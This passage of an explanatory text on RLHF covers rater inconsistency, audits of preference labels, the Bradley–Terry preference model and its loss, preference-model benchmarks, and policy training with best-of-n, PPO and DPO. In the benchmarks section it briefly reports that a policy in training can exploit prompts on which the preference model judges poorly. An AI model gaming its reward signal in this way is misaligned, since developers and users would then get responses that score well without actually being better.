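The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because such an answer can seem either balanced or evasive.

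The 25 non-attitudes came from labels the researchers had selected for being inconsistent, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are among all labels. The researchers also defined non-attitudes partly by content, reasoning that people have little to prefer in a routine greeting. PRISM's labels are scores, which people find harder to give consistently than comparisons. Someone who scores a greeting at 10 one day and 100 the next might still reliably prefer it to a rude reply.

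In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people scored how harmful various prompts were. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. More consistent raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. They aren't necessarily better judges, because someone who scores almost everything near the top of the scale will also look consistent. The analysis did not measure how often removing inconsistent raters would change which response counts as more helpful.

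Ghafouri and colleagues concede that raters probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, and that comparing two actual responses can be more direct than answering an abstract question. They also accept that a person who chooses the same response in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that may be worth training on. They leave open how common non-attitudes are in real training data and whether filtering them out improves preference models.

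The researchers argue that inattention alone doesn't explain the inconsistency, because it persisted among raters who passed attention checks and varied with wording and content. They suggest that developers repeat a few items to check how stable their labels are. The ten-person retest did this with comparisons, and its results support the view that comparisons can be unstable as well as scores.

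### Audits of Anthropic's labels

Many later projects have reused Anthropic's comparisons, so researchers have checked the labels for errors. Two audits used language models, not people, to decide which labels were wrong.

For the first audit, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, had GPT-4 judge about 76,000 training pairs four times each. GPT-4 chose the same response as the rater at least three times for 51,714 pairs, and the other response at least three times for 20,938. It split evenly on 2,368. The researchers excluded a small number of pairs for other reasons, such as two identical responses or harmful text in the chosen response.

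When GPT-4 made a clear choice, it agreed with the raters 71% of the time. Two human raters agree about as often, so the 20,938 reversals are not a count of mistakes. GPT-4 was also told to value helpfulness and harmlessness equally, whereas Anthropic's raters judged each in a separate task. The printed prompt puts the rater's chosen response first, so any tendency to favour the first response would have raised the agreement.

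Anthropic's helpfulness data came in three batches. Among test pairs where GPT-4 had a clear choice, it agreed with the raters on 76% in the first batch, 68% in the second and 55% in the third. The responses in the third batch came from models already trained with RLHF, so its raters, like Meta's for Llama 2, were probably often choosing between two good responses.

Song, Watson and colleagues at Google (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, searched more selectively, looking for labels that conflict with those on similar conversations. For each of 160,800 training pairs, they found 15 others with similar prompts. They showed a language model one of these labelled pairs as an example and measured how much it changed the model's probability of choosing the rater's preferred response. They flagged the roughly 5% of pairs with the most unusual results. Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each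 flagged pair with the similar pair that contradicted it most.

Gemini classified 3,873 records as flawed among the flagged pairs and their neighbours. It classified 32.4% of flagged pairs as flawed, compared with 14.9% of randomly chosen pairs. The method therefore finds suspicious labels at about twice the rate of random checking, but both rates depend on Gemini's classifications.

Song and colleagues tested Gemini's judgment on a separate set of test pairs by adding Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 as arbiters. All three models agreed on only 48% of the pairs, mainly because they differed in how readily they called a label wrong. Gemini had confirmed 191 errors, but all three models confirmed only 38. The researchers collected no new human judgments, and they acknowledge that language models may agree because they share assumptions. When they repaired the flagged training labels and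 trained a new model, accuracy on the original test set rose only from 68.5% to 69.0%.

### Whose judgment the model learns

High agreement is a sign of good data only if raters are supposed to reach the same answer. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that raters can have:

- **Extension:** raters apply the designers' own judgment to cases that the designers don't have time to decide. The designers can overrule them.
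- **Evidence:** raters give designers information, either about facts, such as whether a response is true, or about what a community believes or prefers.
- **Authority:** raters help decide how the system should behave, because they represent the wider population.

Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension because OpenAI's researchers screened raters for agreement with them and wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Coyne classifies Anthropic's project as evidence because Bai and colleagues let raters interpret "helpful" for themselves and hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd".

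On this view, 63% agreement with the researchers would have been a serious problem for OpenAI but less clearly one for Anthropic, because raters who only repeated the researchers' views would have given Anthropic no independent evidence.

Agreement between raters is a reasonable check when they apply a designer's standard or judge a fact. Coyne argues that it is the wrong check when they represent a population's preferences, because they should then disagree about as much as the population does. To learn those preferences, developers should record how many people chose each response, not just which one won.

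Coyne also suggests that raters may disagree partly because their role is unclear. OpenAI asked InstructGPT's raters to ensure that responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". A rater could take this as a request to apply company policy, community standards or their own views.

Neither company's small group of raters can be assumed to represent the public. OpenAI found that preference models trained on some raters' choices predicted other raters' choices almost as accurately (69.6%) as those of the raters they were trained on (72.4%). But all of these raters worked on the same project, so the result is weak evidence of how well the models would predict the choices of people with different backgrounds.

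Datasets that record raters' backgrounds allow researchers to study such differences, but Coyne notes that few have suitably diverse or representative raters, partly because of the cost. PluriHarms, released in 2026, includes demographic and psychological information, but its labels concern harm. Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in their consistency, so developers can't screen out inconsistent raters by background. That finding doesn't address whether people with different backgrounds prefer different responses.

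Even detailed knowledge of a person may not be enough to predict what they will find helpful. In the study with the three-day retest, participants provided personal details about themselves. Under ordinary instructions, they preferred the answer personalised with those details in 38.7% of comparisons and the answer written without them in 41.9%.

Coyne recommends breaking raters' work into separate questions and choosing the right people for each. A housing lawyer could judge whether a message to a landlord states the tenant's rights correctly, while a representative group of tenants could judge its tone.

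## Turning comparisons into a preference model

Anthropic's raters made about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons, but Bai and colleagues trained their policies on more than 500,000 prompts, so the preference model had to score many responses that no rater had seen.

### A language model that outputs one number

As a language model reads a text, it represents each token in its context as a long list of numbers. Its output layer turns the list for the latest token into a probability for every token that could come next. To make a preference model, developers remove this layer and put in a much smaller one that produces a single number. If $h_1$ to $h_d$ are the numbers for the last token of a prompt $x$ and response $y$, and $w_1$ to $w_d$ are learned weights, the score is

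$$r(x, y) = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_dh_d$$

*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this design as widely used. Training usually adjusts the whole model, including the layers below the new one.

The score comes from the last token because the model has processed the whole response only at that point. Bai and colleagues marked the end with a special token, which had improved accuracy in Anthropic's earlier tests. This may be because a few final words can reverse the meaning of a text, and without a marker the model has no signal that the text is complete.

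Huo and colleagues give an example in which someone asks what mitochondria do in a cell. One preference model gave 1.23 to a short, correct answer and −0.92 to a longer one that wrongly said they make proteins. We can't tell from the scores whether the second answer scored lower because of its error, its length or both.

Developers also have to choose which language model to start from. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter model trained on written demonstrations, even for the largest InstructGPT, because a preference model with 175 billion parameters took more compute to run and its training could be unstable. For Llama 2, Meta started from its own chat models so that the preference model would have the same knowledge as the policy. Otherwise, it might reward invented facts that it couldn't identify as false.

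### From scores to probabilities

To learn from comparisons, the model needs a rule that connects two scores to a choice. Nearly all preference models use one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Suppose each response has a positive strength $s$, and a rater chooses response A with a probability equal to its share of the total:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{s_A}{s_A + s_B}$$

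A response three times as strong as its rival would win 75% of the time. Strengths must be positive but a score can be any number, so the rule sets $s = e^{r}$. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_A}$ then gives

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The last expression is the logistic function of the score gap, written $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$. The preference model predicts that raters will split evenly at a gap of 0, and that 73% will prefer A at a gap of 1, 88% at 2, and 95% at 3. The two answers about mitochondria were 2.15 points apart, which implies that about 90% of raters would choose the correct one.

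Chess Elo ratings follow the same rule on a different scale. A player $\Delta$ Elo points ahead should win a fraction $1/(1 + 10^{-\Delta/400})$ of games, so one point of preference model score equals $400/\ln 10$, or about 174, Elo points. Bai and colleagues reported raters' choices between models in Elo points, and converted the preference model's scores to the same unit to compare its predictions with those choices.

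The rule assumes that every response to a prompt can be scored on a single scale. If A scores 2 points above B and B scores 2 above C, A must score 4 above C and be preferred to C 98% of the time. Bai and colleagues expected the true figure in such cases to be lower. The rule also treats raters as interchangeable. A prediction of 73% could mean that everyone leans slightly towards A, or that 73% of people firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B.

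### The loss for one comparison

Training searches for parameters that make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice, developers minimise the negative logarithm of that probability, called the loss. For one comparison it is

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

For the tenant with broken heating, a partly trained preference model might score the short message at 1.5 and the essay on landlords' duties at 0.5, a gap of 1.

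| Rater's choice | Probability the model gave it | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The message | 73% | 0.31 |
| The essay | 27% | 1.31 |

If the scores had been equal, the loss would have been 0.69 whichever response the rater chose.

The training algorithm then changes the parameters to reduce the loss. The push on the score gap is proportional to the probability the model gave the rejected response. The push widens the gap with a strength of 0.27 if the rater chooses the message, and narrows it with a strength of 0.73 if the rater chooses the essay.

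Now suppose many raters judge this pair and 73% choose the message. When the gap is 1, the model's predicted probability matches that share. Each label for the message then widens the gap with a weight of 0.27, and each label against it narrows the gap with a weight of 0.73. The total push is $0.73 \times 0.27$ in both directions, so the gap settles at 1. In practice most pairs have only one label, so the model has to learn these proportions from many similar pairs.

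### Why a single score has no fixed meaning

Adding 10 to both scores in a comparison leaves the gap, the predicted probability and the loss unchanged. The amount can even differ from prompt to prompt, because raters only compare responses to the same prompt. For any function $c$ of the prompt, the scores

$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)$$

fit the comparisons exactly as well as the original ones. A poem with a score of 2 is therefore not necessarily better than a tax explanation with a score of 1.

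Developers often choose a zero point for convenience. Ouyang and colleagues shifted InstructGPT's scores so that the raters' demonstrations averaged zero. To compare preference models, Bai and colleagues subtracted each model's average score on several thousand held-out examples. Both methods shift all of a model's scores by the same amount, so they don't make scores for different prompts comparable.

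Preference model scores are less arbitrary in practice than the formula allows, because the same parameters score every prompt. When Meta asked people to rate single responses from one to seven, with three reviews for each, average scores rose with average ratings. This suggests that scores carry some information across prompts, although the loss does not guarantee this.

### Rankings, margins and ratings

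InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine responses at a time. Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled all the resulting comparisons together and trained the preference model on them. In a ranking of nine, each response appears in eight comparisons, so the model was trained on the same text eight times in a single pass through the data. It overfitted, meaning that it learned details of the training examples that did not help with new ones.

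The researchers solved this by processing all the comparisons from one ranking together and averaging their losses:

$$\text{loss for one prompt} = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Each response now contributed to one update instead of eight, and accuracy on new comparisons improved considerably. Training also took less compute, because the model processed each response only once. The averaging gives every prompt equal weight, however many responses the rater ranked.

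Overfitting also led Bai and colleagues and Meta to train on their data only once. This may be too cautious. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained many preference models with different settings, and eight of their best 18 were trained on the data twice.

The basic loss ignores how strongly the rater preferred a response. Meta added a margin $m$ for Llama 2:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m)$$

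With a margin of 1, a score gap of 1 gives a loss of 0.69, the same as equal scores would give without a margin, and a gap of 2 gives a loss of 0.31. Meta tried two sets of margins, one with a margin of 1 for "significantly better" pairs and the other with a margin of 3. Both used smaller margins for weaker preferences and none for near-ties. Accuracy on the "significantly better" pairs rose from 79.1% to 80.4% with the smaller set and 80.7% with the larger set, but the larger set slightly reduced accuracy on near-ties. It also pushed scores into two separate clusters, which Meta warned could affect reinforcement learning. Adding a margin also means that a score gap no longer translates directly into the probability of a choice.

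Another option is to train the model on ratings instead of comparisons. This method, called regression, minimises the squared difference between the predicted rating and the rater's. Wang and colleagues could compare the two methods fairly because their raters had both rated and compared the same HelpSteer2 responses. On RewardBench, a model that predicted only helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, and the best Bradley–Terry model trained from scratch scored 92.7, a difference too small to favour either method. Training first with regression and then on comparisons raised the score to 93.7, and a further adjustment raised it to 94.1, the highest of more than 140 models on the benchmark in October 2024.

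Ratings, unlike comparisons, put responses to different prompts on a common scale. The scale's reliability depends on how consistently raters use it, and the two kinds of label don't convert well into each other. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues found that comparisons derived from differences in ratings trained weaker Bradley–Terry models than comparisons made directly by raters.

### Learning from public votes first

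Paid comparisons are expensive, but many websites already record which text people preferred. Bai and colleagues therefore trained their preference models in three stages: ordinary language model pretraining, then millions of pairs from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, and finally their own raters' comparisons. On the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, votes show which of two answers readers preferred. For Wikipedia, they looked for edits that undid suspected vandalism and counted the restored text as better.

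Anthropic had earlier tested this middle stage on summaries, common sense and ethical judgments. It helped most when comparisons for the final task were scarce. With 500 pairs, it clearly improved models above about a billion parameters but did little for smaller ones.

The researchers got better results when they discarded part of the ranking. They labelled text A "good" and text B "bad" and taught the model to prefer the correct label for each text, instead of teaching it that A beats B. This raised later accuracy by about 5 percentage points with 500 pairs from the final task and 2 points with 5,000. The likely reason is that a detailed ranking learned from one website can conflict with the ranking needed for the final task, which leaves the model more to unlearn than a rough division into good and bad would.

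### Preference models that write before they choose

A score comes with no explanation, but some preference models keep the language model's ability to write, so they can compare two responses in words before choosing the better one.

Wang and colleagues trained such a model on the reasons raters gave for their choices, and it scored 88.1 on RewardBench. A version trained to name the better response without giving reasons scored 90.0, and an ordinary Bradley–Terry model trained on the same comparisons scored 91.5. The first model may have scored lowest because it learned to imitate the style of raters' explanations, which people often write after they have decided, instead of learning how to find the better response.

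Recent general-purpose models can judge responses without being trained on such explanations, and Malik and colleagues tested several of them in 2025. Google's reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the correct answer for 89.8% of mathematics prompts, compared with 77.6% for the preference model with the best overall score. Working through a problem probably helps when the answer can be checked. But on everyday requests where three of the four responses missed the point in some way, Gemini chose correctly 80.5% of the time, compared with 98.4% for the preference model.

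The instructions given to a judge also matter. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested one version of Claude 3.5 with judging prompts from two chatbot benchmarks. The model picked the correct solution to mathematics problems 86% of the time with one prompt and 63% with the other. Written judgments are slower to produce than scores. Frick and colleagues had preference models score 32 responses to each prompt, but gave the judges only pairs because larger comparisons were impractical.

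### How often the predictions are right

The usual measure of a preference model is the share of new comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the response the rater chose. A random guess would be right 50% of the time.

| Preference model | Test comparisons | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Raters whose choices it trained on | 72.4% |
| InstructGPT | Other raters | 69.6% |
| Llama 2, helpfulness | "Significantly better" | 80.7% |
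| Llama 2, helpfulness | "Better" | 67.5% |
| Llama 2, helpfulness | "Slightly better" | 60.9% |
| Llama 2, helpfulness | "Negligibly better or unsure" | 54.7% |
| Anthropic | First batch of responses | 74% |
| Anthropic | Second batch | 70% |
| Anthropic | Third batch | 67% |

These figures depend on the test as much as on the model. Llama 2's helpfulness model was right on 63.2% of Meta's own helpfulness comparisons but 72.0% of Anthropic's, even though Meta built it mainly to judge Llama 2's responses, because Meta's test contained many pairs of similar quality. InstructGPT's 72.4% may be close to the best possible, since noise in its raters' choices limits accuracy to somewhere between about 73% and 84%.

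The accuracy of Anthropic's preference model fell from batch to batch because the responses got better. According to Bai and colleagues, good responses are harder to tell apart because they differ in subtler ways, appear less often in the training data, and tend to have similar scores.

Meta argued that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving an assistant. That is reasonable early in training, when the policy writes many poor responses. Later, most of its responses are good, and progress depends on the fine distinctions that preference models get wrong most often. This is why Bai and colleagues expected diminishing returns, and it is one of their arguments for collecting fresh comparisons from each improved policy.

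### Whether the probabilities can be trusted

Accuracy measures how often the model gives the higher score to the response people preferred, while calibration measures whether its confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, people prefer the higher-scoring response in 73% of pairs with a score gap of 1 and 88% of pairs with a gap of 2. A model can be well calibrated but not very accurate if there are many pairs where it can't tell which response is better and it gives those pairs small gaps.

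Bai and colleagues checked their preference models' calibration by grouping new comparisons by score gap. Models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated. Those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident, meaning that the higher-scoring response won a little more often than predicted.

This result holds only for responses like those in the training data. On a separate set of comparisons written partly by Anthropic's researchers, the preference model was right 86% of the time but made three extremely confident errors, including its choice of the misleading answer about US presidential elections. Calibration also worsened at high scores. Bai and colleagues used the scores to predict how much raters would prefer their trained policies, and the predictions were too high, partly because raters' live conversations differed from the prompts used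 to calculate the scores.

### Larger models and more comparisons

For helpfulness data, Bai and colleagues fitted a formula that relates accuracy to the number of parameters $P$ and the number of comparisons $D$:

$$\text{Accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.015 \log\left(\frac{D}{80{,}000}\right) + 0.007 \log\left(\frac{P}{100 \text{ billion}}\right)$$

If the logarithms are natural, doubling the number of comparisons adds about one percentage point of accuracy, and using ten times as many parameters adds about 1.6. Gaining three points from data alone would require more than seven times as many comparisons. The formula can't hold indefinitely, because it puts no upper limit on accuracy, and rater noise does. But the accuracy of Meta's preference models was still rising after more than a million comparisons.

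The pattern is also less regular for other data. When Bai and colleagues trained on comparisons of summaries, accuracy changed sharply between models of a few hundred million and a few billion parameters. They suspected this was because a 6-billion-parameter model had written the summaries.

The starting model's existing abilities can matter more than its size. Malik and colleagues found that preference models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, which is strong in mathematics, were better at judging mathematical answers than those built on Llama models ten times as large.

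Huo and colleagues measured how much preference training adds to this existing knowledge. They froze various models and trained a small classifier on the numbers that feed the score to predict people's labels for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Averaged across six qualities, the classifier was right 79.6% of the time for the best 8-billion-parameter preference model and 75.2% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model with no such preference training. Most of the information was therefore present in an ordinary chat model.

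Preference models also varied widely in what they represented. With one 13-billion-parameter model, the classifier identified coherent responses 90.9% of the time but did little better than chance at separating harmful responses from harmless ones (54.5%). But a quality the classifier can detect may not affect the score, so this method can't show what the model rewards.

### Benchmarks for preference models

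Developers compare preference models on standard test sets. The most widely used, RewardBench, has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. By late 2024 the top models picked the better response more than 93% of the time, which made it hard to tell them apart.

Malik and colleagues built a harder successor in 2025, with 1,865 prompts. About 70% came from real conversations that no one had published, so developers couldn't have trained on them. In most categories, the model must pick the one good response out of four, so random guessing would score 25%. The same preference models typically scored about 20 points lower than on the original. This table gives the accuracy of some leading models.

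| Model | Mathematics | Precise instructions | Factuality | Focus | Safety | Ties | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 77.6 | 66.3 | 84.6 | 98.4 | 96.7 | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b (judge) | 72.7 | 54.4 | 87.2 | 96.8 | 91.3 | 90.1 | 82.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (judge) | 89.8 | 61.9 | 75.5 | 80.5 | 88.1 | 81.1 | 79.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 (judge) | 74.9 | 41.9 | 82.7 | 86.2 | 89.5 | 83.7 | 76.5 |
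| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 69.9 | 41.9 | 81.3 | 86.5 | 88.4 | 88.3 | 76.1 |

The highest-scoring of the five models has only 8 billion parameters. All five score lowest on precise instructions, such as a request to answer without using the letter "u". The "ties" category contains questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A model does well in this category if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one and gives correct answers, such as red and green, similar scores.

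Most of these categories test whether a response is correct or follows the request, and Malik and colleagues deliberately avoided matters of taste. Frick and colleagues included taste by using 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put their own questions to two anonymous models and choose the better reply. The best preference model agreed with 66.6% of the votes, and a combination of several language model judges agreed with 68.6%. So a preference model can score very well on a benchmark with agreed answers and still mispredict about a third of ordinary users' choices.

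### Whether a better preference model makes a better assistant

In 2023, Meta's researchers assumed that, other things being equal, any improvement in a preference model would also improve the assistant. Later experiments support this for one use of preference models, but much less clearly for training the assistant.

The supporting evidence comes from best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several responses and the preference model picks one. *RM-Bench* (2024), another benchmark, found that preference models with higher scores produced larger gains on code and mathematics. Malik and colleagues tested 113 preference models on seven sets of tasks, with each model choosing from 16 responses. Scores on their benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is unsurprising, because picking the best of 16 responses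 is nearly the same task as picking the best of four, which the benchmark requires.

Benchmark scores poorly predicted the results of training, which changes the policy itself. Malik and colleagues used 17 preference models to train copies of the same 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Preference models that did very badly on the benchmark produced weaker assistants, but those with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced assistants of about equal quality.

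Some high-scoring preference models barely improved the policy. These had usually started from a different language model than the policy, even when both descended from the same base model. Training the preference model on different prompts from those used in reinforcement learning also hurt the results, though less. Accuracy on other benchmarks was also only weakly linked to training results.

Frick and colleagues ran the most direct test with human judges. They chose nine preference models with high RewardBench scores and used each one to score 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, they paired the model's highest-scoring response with another of the 16. They then trained nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from pairs without a reinforcement learning loop. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes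 comparing the trained models' responses, without knowing which model was which.

The best of the nine preference models raised the assistant's rating from 1178 to 1216 on an Elo-type scale, enough to beat the original assistant about 55% of the time. Four lowered the rating slightly, though within the margin of error. A 340-billion-parameter preference model came last, and a 7-billion-parameter model beat a 20-billion-parameter one from the same family.

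Among these nine models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse assistants. This doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful, because all nine had been selected for high scores and so differed little, and some developers may have tuned their models to the benchmark. Malik and colleagues also saw signs of such tuning. Accuracy in predicting Chatbot Arena votes was a much better guide to an assistant's quality, and the researchers report a correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark and the assistants' ratings. With only nine models, though, the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.2 and 0.95. The votes in the benchmark and the final ratings also came from the same website, so the result may not apply to other groups of users.

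A preference model's accuracy on its weakest category of prompts predicted the assistant's rating better than its average accuracy did. Frick and colleagues suggest that this is because a policy in training can exploit any kind of prompt on which the preference model judges badly. Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores of different responses are. Earlier research that Malik and colleagues cite found that training depends on how widely a preference model spreads its scores across the policy's responses. A model could rank every response correctly but give them scores so close together that the policy has little to learn from.

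Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to train a new preference model from the same language model as the policy, using the training data and settings of the preference model at the top of a benchmark, instead of downloading that model.

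## Training the assistant against the preference model's score

Once developers have a preference model, they train the policy to write responses that score higher, while limiting how far it moves from the initial policy.

### The score and the penalty

For a prompt $x$, let $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ be the starting policy's probability of writing response $y$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ the trained policy's. The standard aim is to find the policy that maximises

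$$\text{average score} - \beta \times \text{KL}$$

The average is over responses that the trained policy itself writes. KL divergence measures how far that policy has moved from the starting one:

$$\text{KL} = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

KL is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as the trained policy more often produces responses that were rare under the starting policy. Developers choose $\beta$, the amount subtracted from the score for each unit of KL. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that this penalty keeps the policy close to the kinds of response that the preference model can score accurately. The penalty also preserves variety, because without it the policy could end up producing a single high-scoring answer.

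An exact formula gives the best policy under this objective:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The new probability of each response is its starting probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its score, then divided by $Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ is the sum of these products over all responses, so dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the starting policy has only two possible replies to the tenant whose heating is broken. It writes the essay on landlords' duties 90% of the time and the short message 10% of the time, and the message scores 2 points higher. When $\beta = 1$, the message's weight is $0.1 \times e^2 \approx 0.74$ and the essay's is 0.9, so the message's new probability is $0.74/1.64$, or about 45%.

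| $\beta$ | Probability of the message | Gain in average score | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 45% | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 86% | 1.52 | 1.58 |
| 0.25 | 99.7% | 1.79 | 2.28 |

The best policy at $\beta = 1$ still writes the essay more than half the time, although a 2-point gap means that 88% of raters would prefer the message. Always writing the message would raise the average score by 1.8 but increase the KL penalty by 2.3.

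The arbitrary zero point of preference model scores is harmless here, because it cancels when the formula divides by $Z(x)$.

Developers can't apply the formula directly to a real assistant because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response. Instead, they use several methods that approximate the best policy without calculating $Z(x)$.

### Picking the best of several responses

The simplest method, best-of-n sampling, leaves the policy's parameters unchanged. The policy writes $n$ responses to every request, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. This takes more compute per request than writing a single response.

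Choosing in this way still changes the probability of each response the user might see. The resulting KL is

$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which is 1.8 for 16 responses, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000. Only the order of the scores matters. In the landlord example, the user would get the message 19% of the time with two samples and 81% with 16, whether it scored 2 points higher than the essay or 20.

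Developers can make the improvement permanent by fine-tuning the policy on the highest-scoring responses, a method called rejection sampling. Lambert describes it as one of the most widely used and least documented methods in preference training. Successful versions have used 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt. Some developers keep the best response to each prompt, while others keep the highest-scoring responses across all prompts. The second approach is riskier because scores for different prompts aren't strictly comparable and some prompts may drop out of the training data.

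Training a model on its own responses can change its behaviour even if the responses are poorly chosen. Lambert therefore suggests training a second copy on randomly chosen responses. If the copy trained on high-scoring responses does no better than this one, the preference model has added nothing useful.

### Reinforcement learning with PPO

OpenAI trained InstructGPT and Anthropic trained its assistant with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), published in 2017. Both subtracted a penalty of $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_0)$ from each response's score, where $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ are the probabilities that the model being trained and the starting model assign to the response. Over many responses, the penalty averages to $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the two models.

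PPO compares the result with a prediction of how well the policy usually does on that prompt. It makes the response more probable if the result is better than predicted and less probable if it is worse. PPO also limits how much the policy can change in each update. This limit is separate from the KL penalty, which measures the total distance from the starting policy.

Bai and colleagues used a very small penalty of 0.001 per unit of KL. KL usually stayed below 100, so the penalty rarely lowered the score by more than 0.1, and they thought it might be unnecessary. They also found that the policy learned about as efficiently from prompts written by a language model as from prompts written by raters, so they combined 369,000 model-written prompts with 137,000 from raters.

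PPO takes a lot of compute because the policy has to generate new responses throughout training and several large models have to be in use at once. Rafailov and colleagues also say it is often unstable.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, with no separate preference model. Rafailov and colleagues derived it from the formula for the best policy. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the score in terms of that policy:

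$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is still impossible to calculate, but it is the same for every response to a prompt. The Bradley–Terry rule uses only the gap between two scores, so the term cancels:

$$r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}$$

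Putting this gap into the usual preference model loss, with the policy in training, $\pi$, in place of $\pi^*$, gives the DPO loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}\right)$$

The trained policy can also serve as a preference model, because the changes in its probabilities reveal the difference between two responses' scores. In the landlord example with $\beta = 1$, the message rose from 10% to 45%, and the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability is 1.51. The essay fell from 90% to 55%, which gives −0.49. The gap between these logarithms is 2, which equals the difference in scores that produced the new probabilities.

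Training starts with $\pi$ equal to $\pi_0$, so every gap is 0 and every loss is 0.69. Each comparison then makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one, and the update is weighted more heavily when the policy ranks the pair wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model's output could degenerate.

DPO did as well as PPO or better in its original tests on summaries and single-turn dialogue, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters. Lambert reports that later studies with larger models and controlled data have mostly found that it does slightly worse than reinforcement learning, and gives two possible reasons.

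The loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, so it can fall even when the chosen response becomes less probable. Suppose both responses start at 10%, and training lowers the chosen one to 5% and the rejected one to 1%. The loss falls, but 14 percentage points of probability have moved to responses that no rater compared.

DPO also normally learns from a fixed set of responses, often generated by other models, whereas PPO learns from responses generated by the current policy. Some versions of DPO address this by generating and labelling new response pairs during training.

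### Methods in use in 2025 and 2026

Developers of the leading assistants have not published their full training recipes, so the best evidence comes from more openly documented models. Lambert reports in a textbook last revised in November 2026 that developers still use all four approaches.

| Method | Role of the preference model | Example of recent use |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n sampling | Chooses the response to each request | Related techniques in "Pro" tiers of chat assistants |
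| Fine-tuning on the best responses | Chooses training examples | DeepSeek R1, between stages of reinforcement learning |
| PPO and similar algorithms | Scores new responses throughout training | The last stage of DeepSeek R1 |
| DPO and its variants | None | Tülu 3, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 |

Preference training is now usually one stage of several. Tülu 3 was first trained to imitate about a million examples, then trained on about a million preference pairs, and finally trained with reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts whose answers a program could check. DeepSeek R1's last training stage combined correctness checks on reasoning problems with preference models for general requests.

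Several newer models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, are trained differently. Their developers train around ten specialist models, each for its own kind of task, then train a single model to match the specialists.

Lambert recommends that most people start with DPO because it is simple. He considers the data and the starting model far more important than the choice between DPO variants. He expects reinforcement learning to become more common again in preference training because developers have already built the systems to run it for reasoning models.

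### What helpfulness training achieved

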